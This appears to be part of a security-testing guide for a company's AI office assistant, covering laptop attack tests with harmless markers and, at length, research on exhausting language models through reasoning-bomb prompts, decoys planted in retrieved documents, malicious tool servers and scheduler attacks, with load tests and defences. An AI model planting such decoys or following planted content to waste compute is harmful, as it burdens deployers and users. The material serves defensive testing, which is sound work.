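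A company may not know that it needs an update. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenCode, another programming assistant, fixed a critical flaw without telling its users. A vulnerability scanner can't flag a flaw that nobody has listed. Testers should therefore record how far each component is behind its newest version, even if no published flaw affects it. They should also confirm that the laptop refuses an update that someone has altered.

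### Preparing the laptops and recording their state

For the device tests, the office company sets up two identical laptops as it would for a new employee, including the security software. The laptops hold only test accounts and canaries, so the testers can erase them without losing anything.

One laptop receives the attack, and the other receives the same ordinary requests without it. Laptops change constantly as programs save logs and fetch updates, so the second one helps the testers to recognise changes that the attack didn't cause. They save a complete copy of each disk and make the same record before and after every attack:

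| Where | What to record |
|---|---|
| Laptop | Files, running programs, programs that start automatically, network connections |
| Assistant | Approval settings, permitted commands, extensions and their versions, stored notes |
| Accounts | Signed-in devices, access keys, mail-forwarding rules, connected applications |

After an attack, the testers should examine the laptop's disk from another computer if they can, because malicious code still running on the laptop could hide itself from a program there that records the disk's contents.

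### Proving that code ran

To prove that code ran, the testers use a harmless marker. Opening the calculator works for a quick demonstration but leaves little evidence. A better marker is a small program that writes a file containing the time, a random number and the name of the account it ran under. The program changes nothing else and makes no network connections. The laptop's security log should also show that the program started, because an assistant that can write files could create a similar file without running anything.

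To test whether the assistant's **legitimate tools** can be used against the employee, a tester sends an email from an outside address asking the assistant to start the marker. A second tester asks about a delivery, then sends a few ordinary messages, including a thank-you. They repeat this 20 times and record whether the assistant asked for approval and whether its approval request described the command accurately.

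To test for **unsafe software**, a tester plays the employee and asks the assistant to change its own approval settings, permitted commands and extensions. If the model refuses, the tester sends the tool calls that would make those changes directly to the software. If the software accepts them, it has a weakness, because a differently worded request or a new model might lead to the same calls. The testers also open links that contain their own server's address in place of the assistant's, and check whether the server receives an access key.

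For **malicious extensions**, the testers install one they wrote themselves that tries to read a canary outside its own folder and start the marker. They then publish a changed version in a private test marketplace and see whether the laptop installs it without new approval. Uninstalling the extension should remove it from the list and end its access.

### What each credential can reach

The marker shows that an attacker can run code but not what else they could then access. The testers therefore list every credential that the code could have copied, such as login cookies, the mailbox key and the keys that extensions use. They then try each one from another computer on the mailboxes of the test employee, a second employee and the fictional finance director. If a credential is for the model supplier or a booking website, they read its listed permissions instead of using it, because those systems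 are out of scope.

Suppose the assistant's software uses one mailbox key for the whole company, and the copy on one laptop opens the finance director's test mailbox. An attacker who compromised that laptop could expose the mail of all 500 employees.

They then cancel each credential and try it again. They should also do this while the assistant is in the middle of a long task, since the OpenClaw audit found tasks that kept running after their access had been withdrawn. The time between cancelling a credential and its last successful use shows how long a thief could keep using it after the company had noticed the theft.

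### Resetting everything

After each attack, the testers erase the laptop and restore the saved copy of its disk. Deleting the marker and uninstalling the extension isn't enough, because the attack may have changed something the testers didn't think to check. They also replace every access key and password, and delete the assistant's new notes, forwarding rules and connected applications. Then they sign in, let the laptop synchronise with the company's systems and compare its state with the original record. If the extension comes back, an online account has probably reinstalled it, and a real attack could return in the same way even after the laptop is replaced.

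## How requests and documents exhaust an assistant

An attacker can make an assistant unavailable by keeping its computers busy or using up its budget, without taking over a device or making the assistant leak anything. The oldest method is a flood, in which the attacker sends more requests than the service can handle. OWASP's previous top ten covers this risk in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which lists floods, inputs too long for the model, and unusually demanding queries.

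A flood of requests is fairly easy to notice, and a limit on requests per person stops much of it. A few requests that each need a lot of computation can stay within that limit. Gu and colleagues compare them to older attacks on conventional software, in which a short, carefully chosen piece of text makes a program take its slowest path.

Suppose the office assistant accepts ten requests a minute from each employee. Ten questions about delivery dates stay within that limit, and so do ten puzzles that each keep the model working for several minutes.

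### What one request costs

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages in how a language model handles a request, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model reads the whole context in one pass and stores intermediate results in a working memory called the KV cache. During decode, it writes the reply one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each. Reading a token therefore usually takes less computation than writing one. A longer reply also occupies the server's memory for more time.

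Many newer models write reasoning tokens, which are tokens they generate while working on a problem, before the final answer. Users often can't see them, but someone has to pay for them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as:

C ≈ κ(input + reasoning + output tokens)

Here C is the cost and κ is the average cost of processing one token. An attacker who can't make the input much longer can still increase the number of reasoning or output tokens.

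The amplification factor is the work, time or cost of an attack request divided by that of comparable ordinary requests. Suppose an ordinary request to the office assistant has 3,000 input tokens, 500 reasoning tokens and 200 output tokens, or 3,700 in total. If an attack raises the reasoning to 20,000 tokens and leaves the rest unchanged, the total is 23,200 and the amplification factor is about 6.3.

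The bill can grow faster than the token count because providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) lists prices for GPT-5.5 Pro of $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens, including reasoning tokens. At those prices, the cost of the example request rises from about 37 cents to $5.63, a factor of 15. An amplification factor is therefore hard to interpret without its unit and the ordinary request used for comparison.

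The formula also treats every generated token as needing the same amount of compute. In practice, later tokens in a long reply need somewhat more, because the model uses all the preceding text to generate each one.

Attackers can raise these costs in several ways:

| Mechanism | What the attacker controls | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed stopping | The prompt | The length of the reply |
| Prolonged reasoning | The prompt | Reasoning tokens, and sometimes the reply |
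| Costly content in documents | A page, file or email that the assistant reads | Reasoning tokens in another person's request |
| Repeated tool calls | A tool's description or results | The number of steps and the text read at each one |
| Pressure on memory and scheduling | The size and timing of several requests | Everyone's waiting time |
| Poisoned training | Some of the training data | Replies from the trained model |

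### From sponge examples to replies that don't stop

Li and colleagues trace the idea to *Sponge Examples*, a 2021 paper that was among the first to show that specially made inputs could raise a neural network's energy use and response time. Its search method repeatedly changed inputs and kept those that used the most energy or time. Some of these early attacks packed as many tokens as possible into the input, but they relied on a component that most current chat models lack.

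Models that write long replies gave attackers a more direct method. A reply normally ends when the model generates a special end token or reaches a limit the deployer set. Some prompts make the end token less likely, so the model keeps writing.

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested two automated ways to find prompts that cause very long replies, using only the model's replies to judge each prompt. Reply length was measured against the context window, the amount of text a model is built to handle at once. Against Phi-3, a small open model, the simpler method used prompts of three to seven tokens. The replies averaged 1.39 times the context window, and 25% were at least twice as long as the window. With the stronger method, the average rose to 2.70 times the window, and 64% of replies were at least twice as long as it. In 46% of the stronger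 method's trials, the model was still writing when it reached the test's limit.

These results show how badly one small model can fail to stop, but not that the same prompts would work on a large commercial model. Liu and colleagues tried Engorgio, an older attack that needs access to a model's internals to construct its prompts, on ten models they could query only from outside. The replies averaged between 282 and 731 tokens, depending on the prompt length, while replies to simple factual questions averaged 1,158.

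Li and colleagues designed ThinkTrap for models whose internals the attacker can't see. They tested 20-token prompts on eight models through a public service. ThinkTrap generally produced longer replies than four other methods, though one of those did better on Llama 3.2 when the search budget was very small. To save computing, they cut off every reply at 4,096 tokens. A reasoning model can easily reach that length without being attacked. In Liu and colleagues' tests, problems from a school mathematics competition took an average of 11,926 tokens.

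ThinkTrap's most dramatic result comes from the researchers' own server, which had 16 specialised processors. Five attack requests a minute increased response times by up to 100 times and cut throughput (the work completed in a given time) to as little as 1% of normal. In extreme cases, the service failed completely. The paper's abstract mentions the fall to 1% directly after its tests of commercial services, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that a commercial service had collapsed.

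### Prompts that prolong reasoning

How long a reasoning model works on a problem depends partly on how hard the problem appears. This is useful for difficult questions, but it also lets whoever writes a prompt influence how much computation the model uses. People can misjudge which problems will take the most reasoning. Kumar and colleagues found that three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku puzzle, compared with 8,923 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

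A prompt can exhaust an assistant without containing a puzzle. In *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking*, Mou, Ni and colleagues (2026) gave models a role that typically involves hesitation and repeated checking, then asked an ordinary question. Across five models, the average number of generated tokens rose by factors of 2.5 to 7.6. The largest increase on a single question was 208-fold.

Qwen 3.5 Plus generated an average of 22,270 tokens under this attack, 16,848 of them in the visible answer. An employee who had asked a short question would notice a reply of that length. An attacker who only wants to run up costs might not care, because the company pays for the tokens anyway.

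### Costly content in retrieved documents

In the attacks described so far, the attacker sends the prompt. In OverThink, the attacker instead plants a decoy problem in material the assistant will read while answering someone else. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, but the attacker wants the answer to stay the same.

Suppose the packaging firm's web page contains such a decoy. An employee asks the office assistant for the firm's delivery terms, and the page enters the context. The model works on the decoy as well as the question, then gives the correct terms. The employee sees only a slow reply, and the company pays for thousands of hidden tokens. The same happens each time someone else asks about the firm, with no further work by the attacker. A limit on requests per person doesn't help much, because every request comes from a legitimate user.

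Kumar and colleagues found that reasoning tokens increased 13-fold on questions about current facts, 46-fold on questions about encyclopedia passages and 12-fold on stories that require several steps of reasoning. Decoys in images increased them by up to 2.7-fold. The researchers also tested programming assistants with decoys in code, project descriptions and skill files, which caused increases of up to 17-fold.

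Mou and colleagues got much lower figures when they ran an OverThink-style attack for comparison. It multiplied the number of tokens that four reasoning models generated by only 1.05 to 3.2. The two papers may have implemented the attack differently, but part of the gap is probably because Mou and colleagues' questions already required a lot of reasoning. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, the decoy added about 9,850 reasoning tokens to a normal 4,140, which made the reasoning 3.4 times as long. Adding the same number to a question that normally needed 200 would have made the reasoning about 50 times as long.

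Documents can also prolong reasoning by contradicting each other. *CODE* (2026) describes an attack that plants contradictory material in a searchable collection, so that the model spends longer trying to resolve the contradictions. Anyone who can edit a shared folder could attempt this against the office assistant. Documents added in good faith, such as three versions of the same contract, could have a similar effect, so a slow answer isn't proof of an attack.

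### Repeated tool calls

A limit on the length of one reply doesn't limit how many replies an agent writes while completing a task. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) exploits this through a malicious tool server, a program that offers tools to an assistant. The attacker changes only the server's text, which leads the agent to spread one job over many calls and write a passage of a chosen length at each one. The agent can still complete the user's task. *Clawdrain* (2026) applies the same idea to OpenClaw.

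The supplier of the office assistant's travel-booking extension would be well placed to do this. An employee who asks for a hotel would still get one, but the assistant would make 20 calls to book it instead of two.

Twenty calls make the model read far more than ten times as much text as two calls, because it rereads the growing context at every step. If the context starts at 3,000 tokens and each call adds 1,000, the model reads 7,000 tokens over two steps (3,000 + 4,000) and 250,000 over twenty, or about 36 times as many. Suppliers can reduce the computation by reusing stored results for text the model has already read, but each new call still adds text and delay.

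### Shared memory, scheduling and training

A server usually processes many people's requests at once and keeps their KV caches in the same memory. If that memory fills up, the scheduler has to interrupt some requests and resume them later, and the server must then restore or recompute the caches it removed.

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) describes Fill and Squeeze, an attack on this scheduler. The attacker first uses up most of the free memory, then adds just enough load to cause repeated interruptions. Much of the server's work then goes to moving requests in and out of memory. The attacker can estimate how full the memory is by timing the gaps between tokens in the replies they receive. On the model Qwen3-8B, these gaps grew almost in proportion to the memory in use.

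A long reply to one user slows others indirectly, but Fill and Squeeze targets the resource that all users share. A company that runs its own model would have to handle the attack on its own, while one that rents a model depends on the supplier's defences and may notice only that replies to all its employees have slowed.

An attacker who can influence a model's training can exhaust the assistant later without a special prompt. Manu and colleagues cite P-DoS, a 2024 attack that uses altered training data to make a model less likely to end its replies. The attacker has to control some of the data used to adapt the model, so the attack matters mainly to companies that retrain a model on their own mail or documents, or get an adapted model from someone else.

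Safety checks that use a model to inspect requests or replies can also slow down, which delays everyone if all requests pass through the same check.

### What ReasoningBomb measured

Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short, natural-looking puzzles that keep other models reasoning for a long time. They tested the puzzles on seven open models, two of which had no separate reasoning stage, and three commercial models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The attack had three versions, with puzzles limited to 128, 256 or 512 tokens. Each version had 150 puzzles, and the researchers ran each puzzle three times. They used only a tenth of the puzzles on the commercial models to avoid burdening those services.

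The 256-token version produced the longest replies, averaging 18,759 tokens. The paper describes this as six to seven times ordinary use, which is correct if ordinary use means the average of two question sets, short factual questions (1,158 tokens per reply) and trickier everyday puzzles (4,267 tokens per reply). The attack generated 16.2 times as many tokens as the factual questions and 4.4 times as many as the puzzles.

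The averages also hide large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated an average of 401 tokens on the factual questions and 24,701 under attack, about 62 times as many. GPT-5 went from 1,232 to 6,783, about 5.5 times as many. Both results come from small samples, but the difference is large enough that a deployer shouldn't apply the ten-model average to its own assistant.

Much of the effect didn't depend on the special training. Puzzles written by the same model before it was trained for the attack produced an average of 12,201 tokens, so the training made the output only 1.5 times as long. Someone without the skill or equipment to repeat the research could still make an assistant do a lot of unnecessary work.

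The trained model's puzzles were also hard to detect. Liu and colleagues screened prompts with a filter for unnatural text and a language model that checks for attempts to waste computation. On Qwen3-32B, these input checks flagged 0.2% of the prompts from the 512-token version. Adding a check on the start of each reply raised the total to 1.6%. Older attacks that use strange text were much easier to detect, and the input checks caught all the Engorgio prompts.

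The paper's abstract also gives an easily misread "amplification ratio" of 286.7, which is the number of generated tokens divided by the length of the attacker's own prompt. This ratio comes from the 128-token version, with prompts of about 60 tokens and replies of about 17,096. Harmless factual questions already score 36.1, because a short question often gets a much longer reply.

An amplification factor compares an attack with ordinary requests, so the 128-token version would have a factor of about 15 compared with the factual questions. The 256-token version generated more tokens and cost the victim more, but its ratio was only 103.7 because its prompts were longer. The ratio is useful to an attacker who wants to send as little text as possible, but a deployer who multiplied its normal costs by 286.7 would greatly overestimate the damage.

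### How a tenth of the requests can take most of the computing time

An expensive request does more harm to other users if it makes up a larger share of the total work. Suppose a fraction f of all requests are attacks, each costing a times as much as an ordinary one. For every request the service receives, the attacks add fa units of work and the ordinary requests add 1 − f. The attacks' share of the work is therefore:

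fa / (fa + 1 − f)

If a tenth of requests are attacks (f = 0.1) and each uses 6.5 times the resources of a normal request (a = 6.5), attacks use 0.65 / 1.55, or 42%, of the total.

Liu and colleagues report a higher share. They simulated a server that handled one request at a time and allowed replies of up to about 32,000 tokens. When attacks replaced a tenth of the requests, they took 64.3% of the computing time. Solving the formula for a gives about 16, well above the paper's headline figure of six to seven.

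The likely explanation is the choice of ordinary requests. The simulation used only the short factual questions, and in the main tests the attack generated 16.2 times as many tokens as those questions did. Putting 16.2 into the formula gives exactly 64.3%. This calculation isn't in the paper, and the match may be partly a coincidence, because the simulation measured time instead of tokens and its description doesn't name the model.

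The other results fit less well. With attacks at 1% of requests, the formula predicts a share of 14%, but the simulation gave 20.7%. The simulation had only 100 requests, so that result probably depends on a single puzzle. When a tenth of requests were attacks, the number of ordinary requests completed per minute fell by half, from 8.52 to 4.28. If the attacks took 64.3% of the time and ordinary requests took as long as before, it should have fallen to about 3.0. The ordinary requests in the attack run must have been shorter on average, perhaps because the attacks happened to replace some of the slowest ones.

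The simulation still supports the conclusion that a small fraction of requests can take most of a server's time. The exact share depends on which requests count as normal. In an office where employees regularly ask for long reports, the same attacks would take a smaller share of the server's time.

### Running up the bill

Denial of wallet is an attack that exploits the pay-per-use pricing of rented models. The supplier can keep providing more computing power, so the company renting the model may run out of money rather than capacity.

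Suppose an attacker gets the office assistant to generate 10,000 replies of 30,000 tokens each, at a price of $20 per million generated tokens. Those 300 million tokens would cost $6,000. If the company had capped each reply at 4,000 tokens, including reasoning, they would have cost at most $800. Such a cap can cut off legitimate work, though. Both figures leave out the cost of reading the context. At the $270 per million that Kumar and colleagues quote for GPT-5.5 Pro, the uncapped replies would cost $81,000.

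At ten requests a minute, one account could send all 10,000 in under 17 hours. If the attacker plants a decoy in a popular document instead, the employees send the requests, and no single account stands out.

The person who sends the requests often doesn't pay for them. Employees use the office assistant for free, and the deployer pays for their use. Many public assistants charge a fixed monthly fee. Liu and colleagues consider an attacker who opens several such subscriptions and uses each within its normal limits. The supplier then absorbs the extra cost.

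### Stolen access

A thief with a stolen access key can run up the same bill without knowing how models reason. For example, 300,000 ordinary replies of 1,000 tokens contain as many tokens as the 10,000 long replies above. The thief may use the model for their own purposes or sell access to other people. The individual requests would look normal, so a search for puzzles or unusually long replies wouldn't find them.

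If the thief has an employee's login, their requests pass through the office assistant, so the company's limits still apply. But with the company's own key for the model supplier, the thief can send requests directly to the supplier. Those requests are subject only to the supplier's limits and may not appear in the company's logs.

OWASP's references include an entry on a security incident at Sourcegraph, which makes tools for programmers. The entry's title mentions manipulated API limits and a denial-of-service attack. An attacker who can change the limits doesn't need a clever prompt, so a deployer should guard permission to change them as carefully as the access keys.

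### When extra work becomes an outage

Most of the experiments above counted tokens, which doesn't show that a service failed. Gu and colleagues list conditions that determine whether extra work in a model makes the whole system fail. These include how much spare capacity the system has, whether existing limits cut the work short, whether delays build up in a queue, and what the system does with a late result.

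Spare capacity alone can determine whether an attack slows a service or overwhelms it. Suppose the office company runs its own server, which is normally busy 40% of the time, and attacks replace a tenth of the requests. If each attack takes 6.5 times as much work as an ordinary request, the total work rises by a factor of 1.55 and the server is busy 62% of the time. Employees wait longer, but the service keeps up. If each attack takes 16.2 times as much work, the total rises by a factor of 2.52. The server would have to be busy 101% of the time to keep up, so the queue grows for as long as the attack lasts.

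Small services are also easier to exhaust. If the office assistant receives 50 requests a minute, five attack requests make up a tenth of its traffic, and one employee account can send them. To make up a tenth of the traffic on a public service that receives a million requests a minute, an attacker would need to send 100,000, which would take 10,000 accounts sending ten each. The collapse of ThinkTrap's 16-processor server is therefore better evidence about a company that hosts its own model than about a large supplier. A company that rents its model is also at risk, because suppliers usually limit how much each customer can use per minute. One employee's compute-heavy requests could use up the allowance that all 500 employees share.

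Liu and colleagues kept their tests small to avoid disrupting a public service, so the lack of a commercial outage in their results is only weak evidence that large services can withstand such attacks. The token counts are stronger evidence that individual requests can use a very large amount of computation, and a deployer can check this on its own assistant with a few capped requests.

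## Testing availability and setting limits on work

A few capped requests can show how much work a single request causes. To learn how that work affects other employees, the office company needs a load test, in which testers send a planned mix of requests at a planned rate and time the answers. The company also needs the results to set limits that are tight enough to stop an attack without rejecting employees' requests.

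### Measuring the service that other people get

Latency here means the time between sending a request and receiving the full answer. Testers usually report it as percentiles. Half of all requests finish within the median latency, 95% within the 95th percentile (P95) and 99% within the 99th (P99). An employee who makes 20 requests a day will on average have one slower than the P95 every day and one slower than the P99 every working week. An attack can make these slow requests much slower while the median hardly changes.

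Time to first token is the delay before the reply starts to appear. People notice this delay most if the assistant displays its reply as the model writes it. Testers should time the first token the employee can see, because hidden reasoning tokens come earlier.

Goodput is the number of useful requests completed per second. A server busy with an attacker's puzzles may still complete a lot of work, so testers count only ordinary requests that get a usable answer in time, for example within 30 seconds.

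In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues recommend measuring legitimate users' latency and goodput during an attack and comparing them with the same workload without the attack. An average over everyone's requests would include the attacker's, whose latency matters little.

Testers also need to count refused requests, because latency figures leave them out. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attack on an image-classification system in which a small model on the user's device handles images it is confident about and sends the rest to a larger, shared model. The attacker slightly alters images to make the small model unsure, so that it passes on more of them. At the highest load, the service running the shared model refused about 16% of requests from ordinary users' devices, so the latency of accepted requests understated the damage.

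### Running the load test

The testers start with the assistant's logs from at least two ordinary weeks. They need the time of each request, the number of tokens read and written, the number of tool calls and the latency, but not the text of the messages.

The exact arrival times matter because requests that arrive together queue even without an attack. In the GateDrain simulation, the P99 without an attack was 166 milliseconds when requests arrived independently and 757 milliseconds when all clients sent theirs at the same time. Under attack it was about 1.7 seconds in both cases, which is a tenfold slowdown in the first case but only a twofold slowdown in the second. The office testers should replay the recorded pattern of a busy hour instead of spreading requests evenly. They should not use a quiet hour, because the simulated attack raised the P99 to only 1.6 times its normal level at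 30 requests a second, compared with about 10 times at 50.

The testers should also set **a spending limit**. Suppose the busy hour has 50 requests a minute, and the testers plan one hour without expensive requests, then an hour each with 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. If each of the 540 expensive requests can generate at most 20,000 tokens, their output will cost no more than $216 at $20 per million tokens. The 14,460 ordinary requests, at 700 generated tokens each, add about $200, and reading all the contexts costs extra. A limit of $800 would leave room for that extra cost and stay within the $2,000 agreed for the whole penetration test. The testers should enforce the limit outside the script that sends the requests, since a faulty script may not stop itself.

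**Stop conditions** end the run automatically. For the office assistant, they could be a P95 above 60 seconds for five minutes, more than a tenth of ordinary requests failing, or any slowdown of the production assistant. The testers want to find the load at which service starts to deteriorate, which doesn't require crashing anything.

The isolated copy needs its own account with the model supplier so that the test can't use up the employees' shared allowance. The supplier's written permission should state the highest load the testers may send.

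The resource-intensive requests should be harmless tasks whose resource use the testers have already measured one at a time. A long attachment tests reading, a Sudoku puzzle tests reasoning, a request for a long report tests writing, and a search across many folders tests repeated tool calls. The testers try each kind separately before mixing them, because each may need a different limit.

At each step, resource-intensive requests replace ordinary ones, so the total stays at 50 a minute. If the testers added them to the ordinary requests instead, they couldn't tell whether the service slowed because of the resource-intensive requests or the extra traffic. An hour gives 3,000 requests, so the P99 depends on the slowest 30. In a five-minute run, it would depend on only two or three. The testers should also repeat the step at which service first deteriorates, since a single bad result may be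 due to chance.

Last, the testers measure **recovery** by stopping the resource-intensive requests, continuing the ordinary ones and timing how long the P95 takes to return to normal. A server that is normally busy half the time has only the other half to clear a backlog, so ten minutes of unfinished work takes about 20 minutes to clear. Recovery takes even longer if employees' software automatically resends requests that got no answer. The testers should also cancel some requests halfway and check whether the token count keeps rising, because closing a window doesn't necessarily stop the model.

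### Why a few long requests delay everyone

A simple calculation shows why the slowest requests matter so much. Suppose a server handles one request at a time in order of arrival, and requests arrive independently at random. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result in queueing theory, gives the average wait before the server starts on a request:

W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

W is the average wait, and λ is the average number of requests arriving per second. S is the time the server spends on a request, E[S] is the average of S, and E[S²] is the average of its square. The fraction of time the server is busy is ρ = λE[S], which must be below 1 or the queue will keep growing. At 0.5 requests per second, the results are:

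| Time per request | ρ | E[S²] | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All take 1 second | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 seconds |
| 5% take 15 seconds, the rest 1 second | 0.85 | 12.2 | About 20 seconds |
| The long 5% stop at 4 seconds | 0.575 | 1.75 | About 1 second |

The larger amount of work explains only part of the 20-second wait. If a server were 85% busy with one-second requests, the average wait would be under three seconds. Long requests add more to the wait than the same amount of work in short requests, because people are more likely to arrive during a long one and then have to wait for the rest of it. This is why the formula squares the time each request takes.

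The wait also rises steeply near full capacity. If 7% of requests take 15 seconds, the average wait is about seven minutes, and at 8% the server can't keep up.

If the long requests are all attacks, the server completes 0.475 ordinary requests per second with or without the four-second cutoff, as long as it keeps up with incoming requests. Goodput would not reflect the 20-second wait unless the testers counted only answers that arrived in time.

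Real services process many requests together in batches, and they may add servers when load rises, so the example shows the direction of the effect and is not a forecast for any particular assistant. The table also doesn't show that the cutoff would make a legitimate request fail if it needed 15 seconds.

### Comparing the limits

OWASP recommends most of the following limits but doesn't compare their costs.

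| Limit | What it restricts | What it still allows | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request limit | Requests per person per minute | A few very expensive requests | Blocks quick exchanges and useful scripts |
| Token cap | Text read or written in one model call | Many calls just below the cap | Cuts off long reports and hard problems |
| Tool-call limit | Steps in one task | Expensive work at each step | Leaves long tasks unfinished |
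| Deadline | Time spent on one task | Many tasks at once | Fails more tasks on a slow day |
| Per-user budget | One person's total work in a day | An attack spread over many accounts | Stops heavy users before the day ends |
| Separate queues | Who has to wait behind whom | High total cost | One queue may wait while another has spare capacity |
| Spending alarm | Nothing until someone responds | Any cost before the response | Interrupts staff with false alarms |

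A request limit is easy to set up but ignores how much work each request takes. A daily token budget accounts for that work, so it is the better main limit for the office assistant. But it does little against a ten-minute attack, so the assistant also needs a cap on each task.

The company can use the recorded load to choose its limits. With a cap at the 99th percentile of normal use, 500 employees each making 20 requests a day would reach the cap 100 times a day in total. The company could set the cap higher or let employees approve a larger allowance for a particular task. The second option is better for people who write long reports, as long as the assistant can't approve the increase itself.

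### Enforced caps and requests to be brief

A deployer can also ask the model to keep its reasoning short. Gu and colleagues describe a method called Concise CoT that does only this, and it cut response length by about 48% with almost no loss of accuracy except on mathematics. Another method, CoT-Valve, adjusts the model itself. It shortened the model's reasoning on school maths problems from 741 tokens to 225, with less than a 0.2% drop in accuracy.

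These save money on ordinary requests, but neither guarantees a maximum. Enforcing a limit requires software that counts tokens and stops the model. A model can exceed the requested length, and a user who controls the prompt can remove the instruction. In an attack like OverThink, the decoy would be in the same context as the instruction to be brief and could counteract it.

An enforced cap also works without recognising an attack, so attackers can't get past it by changing their wording. It restricts legitimate requests that exceed it too, but the deployer can use the logs to estimate in advance how many it will affect. A cap is difficult to set for hard reasoning problems, because nobody knows beforehand how much work the next one needs.

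### Limiting work before it happens

An admission cap limits how much work enters a resource-intensive stage, while a cap on results limits only the output. For example, if the office assistant can write at most 500 tokens when it summarises an attachment, the model could still read 300,000 tokens first. Limiting how much attachment text enters the context would prevent this, but the assistant must then tell the employee that it read only part of the document.

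The two kinds of cap are equivalent for text the model writes, because each token takes one step to generate. A limit on output tokens therefore restricts the computation used to generate the output, but not to process the input.

People can easily confuse a limit on results with a limit on work, as image-recognition software shows. In one test that Gu and colleagues discuss, lowering the cap on detected objects reduced the number reported under attack from between 152 and 300 to between six and eight. But the software applied the cap after comparing all the candidate objects, which is the step that takes the most computation, so the test didn't show that the cap saved any of that work. In another system, which tracks objects through a video, researchers put limits before the computation-heavy matching step, and processing time under attack fell from about 140 milliseconds to 13. Gu and colleagues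 found no comparable measurement for services that run language models, so the office company should measure the effect of its own caps.

### PD3F: queues and caps that depend on past behaviour

*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines separate queues with a cap that varies by user. Each user has a queue and a score. After each request, the system compares that request's running time, processor and memory use, and input and output lengths with those of normal requests. A user whose requests look like attacks loses points and has to wait longer for the next turn. Users who haven't been served for a while regain points, up to the starting score.

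The score also sets a soft cap on reply length:

cap = minimum + (score / starting score) × (maximum − minimum)

The minimum cap is twice the length of an average reply. If that average is 200 tokens and the maximum cap is 4,096, a user with half the starting score gets a cap of 2,248 tokens. Beyond the cap, the system makes the model more likely to end its reply but doesn't cut the reply off immediately.

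Zhang and colleagues tested the PD3F defence on six open models. Under one of three attacks, it increased ordinary users' throughput by nearly 500% compared with a first-come, first-served queue. The experiment was a small local simulation in which ten ordinary users each sent five requests. The server handled only one request at a time, which the researchers chose to make the defence as effective as possible. A service that processes requests in batches could benefit much less.

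When there was no attack, PD3F was slightly faster than first come, first served scheduling on four models, but its throughput on Llama 70B was about 40% lower. On a test of general knowledge, the three models checked for accuracy each scored four or five points lower with PD3F. Each sample had only 100 questions, so those drops could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues did not test two weaknesses that would matter for an office assistant. New users begin with a full score, so an attacker with many accounts could send one compute-heavy request from each. And if the text that triggers the heavy computation is in a shared document, the employee who asks about the document loses points for someone else's attack.

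### Bounded Escalation and the price of a total cap

In the GateDrain paper, Gu and colleagues also propose a defence called Bounded Escalation. It limits how many requests each source can send to the shared image-classification model, reserves room in the queue for signed-in users and serves them first. An optional cap applies to all anonymous users combined.

The total cap exists because per-source limits add up. If each source may send B requests at once and then R more per second, n sources can send up to n(B + RT) requests in T seconds. In the simulation, B was 5 and R was 0.69, so 250 false identities could have sent up to 11,600 requests in a minute without exceeding their limits. The total cap allowed at most 917 in the same time, regardless of the number of identities.

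The researchers simulated an attack from 250 identities alongside 25 legitimate clients, 12 of which were signed in. Delays in the table are P99 values for accepted requests.

| Defence | Delay for signed-in users | Delay for all legitimate users | Legitimate anonymous requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Signed-in users first | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation without the total cap | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
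| Bounded Escalation with the total cap | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

In their survey, Gu and colleagues summarise this as a fall in delay from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, while refusals of legitimate anonymous requests rose from 2.8% to 52.1%. The two starting figures come from different rows of the results. The 1.7-second delay was measured with no defence, when the service refused only 0.8% of these requests. The 2.8% refusal rate was measured with every part of the defence except the total cap, when the delay was 1.6 seconds.

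Signed-in users gained almost nothing from the total cap, because serving them first had already protected them. The cap helped anonymous users whose requests the service still accepted, but the service refused the other half of anonymous requests. In a separate set of runs, a cap about twice as high cut refusals to 3%, but the delay returned to about 1.5 seconds.

When this system refuses a request, the small model on the device still answers it. The researchers estimate that overall accuracy for legitimate users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. An office assistant may have no such fallback unless the company keeps a cheaper model for that purpose.

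The office assistant also has no anonymous users. An attacker would use an employee's account, and the simulation didn't cover stolen accounts or attacks by signed-in users. The company can still use the idea of reserving capacity, for example by putting long reports in a separate queue so that they don't delay quick questions.

### When every step stays within its limit

Work can stay within the limit at each stage and still add up to a large total. Suppose the office assistant may generate 4,000 tokens per model call, make 20 calls per task and accept ten tasks a minute from each employee. One account could then generate 800,000 tokens a minute within these limits. At $20 per million tokens, that is $960 an hour. Without a limit on calls per task, there would be no upper bound on the tokens a single task could generate.

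Work can also move to an uncapped stage. In one test of the video-tracking software, the capped matching step stayed fast, but an earlier, uncapped step took 10.85 of the total 10.94 seconds.

The remedy is to give each task one budget that covers all its model calls, searches, retries and safety checks. Before starting a step, the software deducts the most that step could use, and afterwards it returns whatever the step didn't use. If it made the deduction only afterwards, several steps running at once could all start with the same remaining budget.

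A task must not get a new budget by starting another task. This can happen if the assistant sends an email that a colleague's assistant answers, or schedules a job for later. The company therefore also needs a daily limit for each employee and another for the whole service. An attacker who uses up the service-wide limit stops the assistant for everyone, but the limit does cap the total bill.

### When a safety check runs out of time

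Some assistants use a second model to check a request or tool call before carrying it out. If the check doesn't finish before its deadline, the software must either proceed without it (failing open) or refuse (failing closed).

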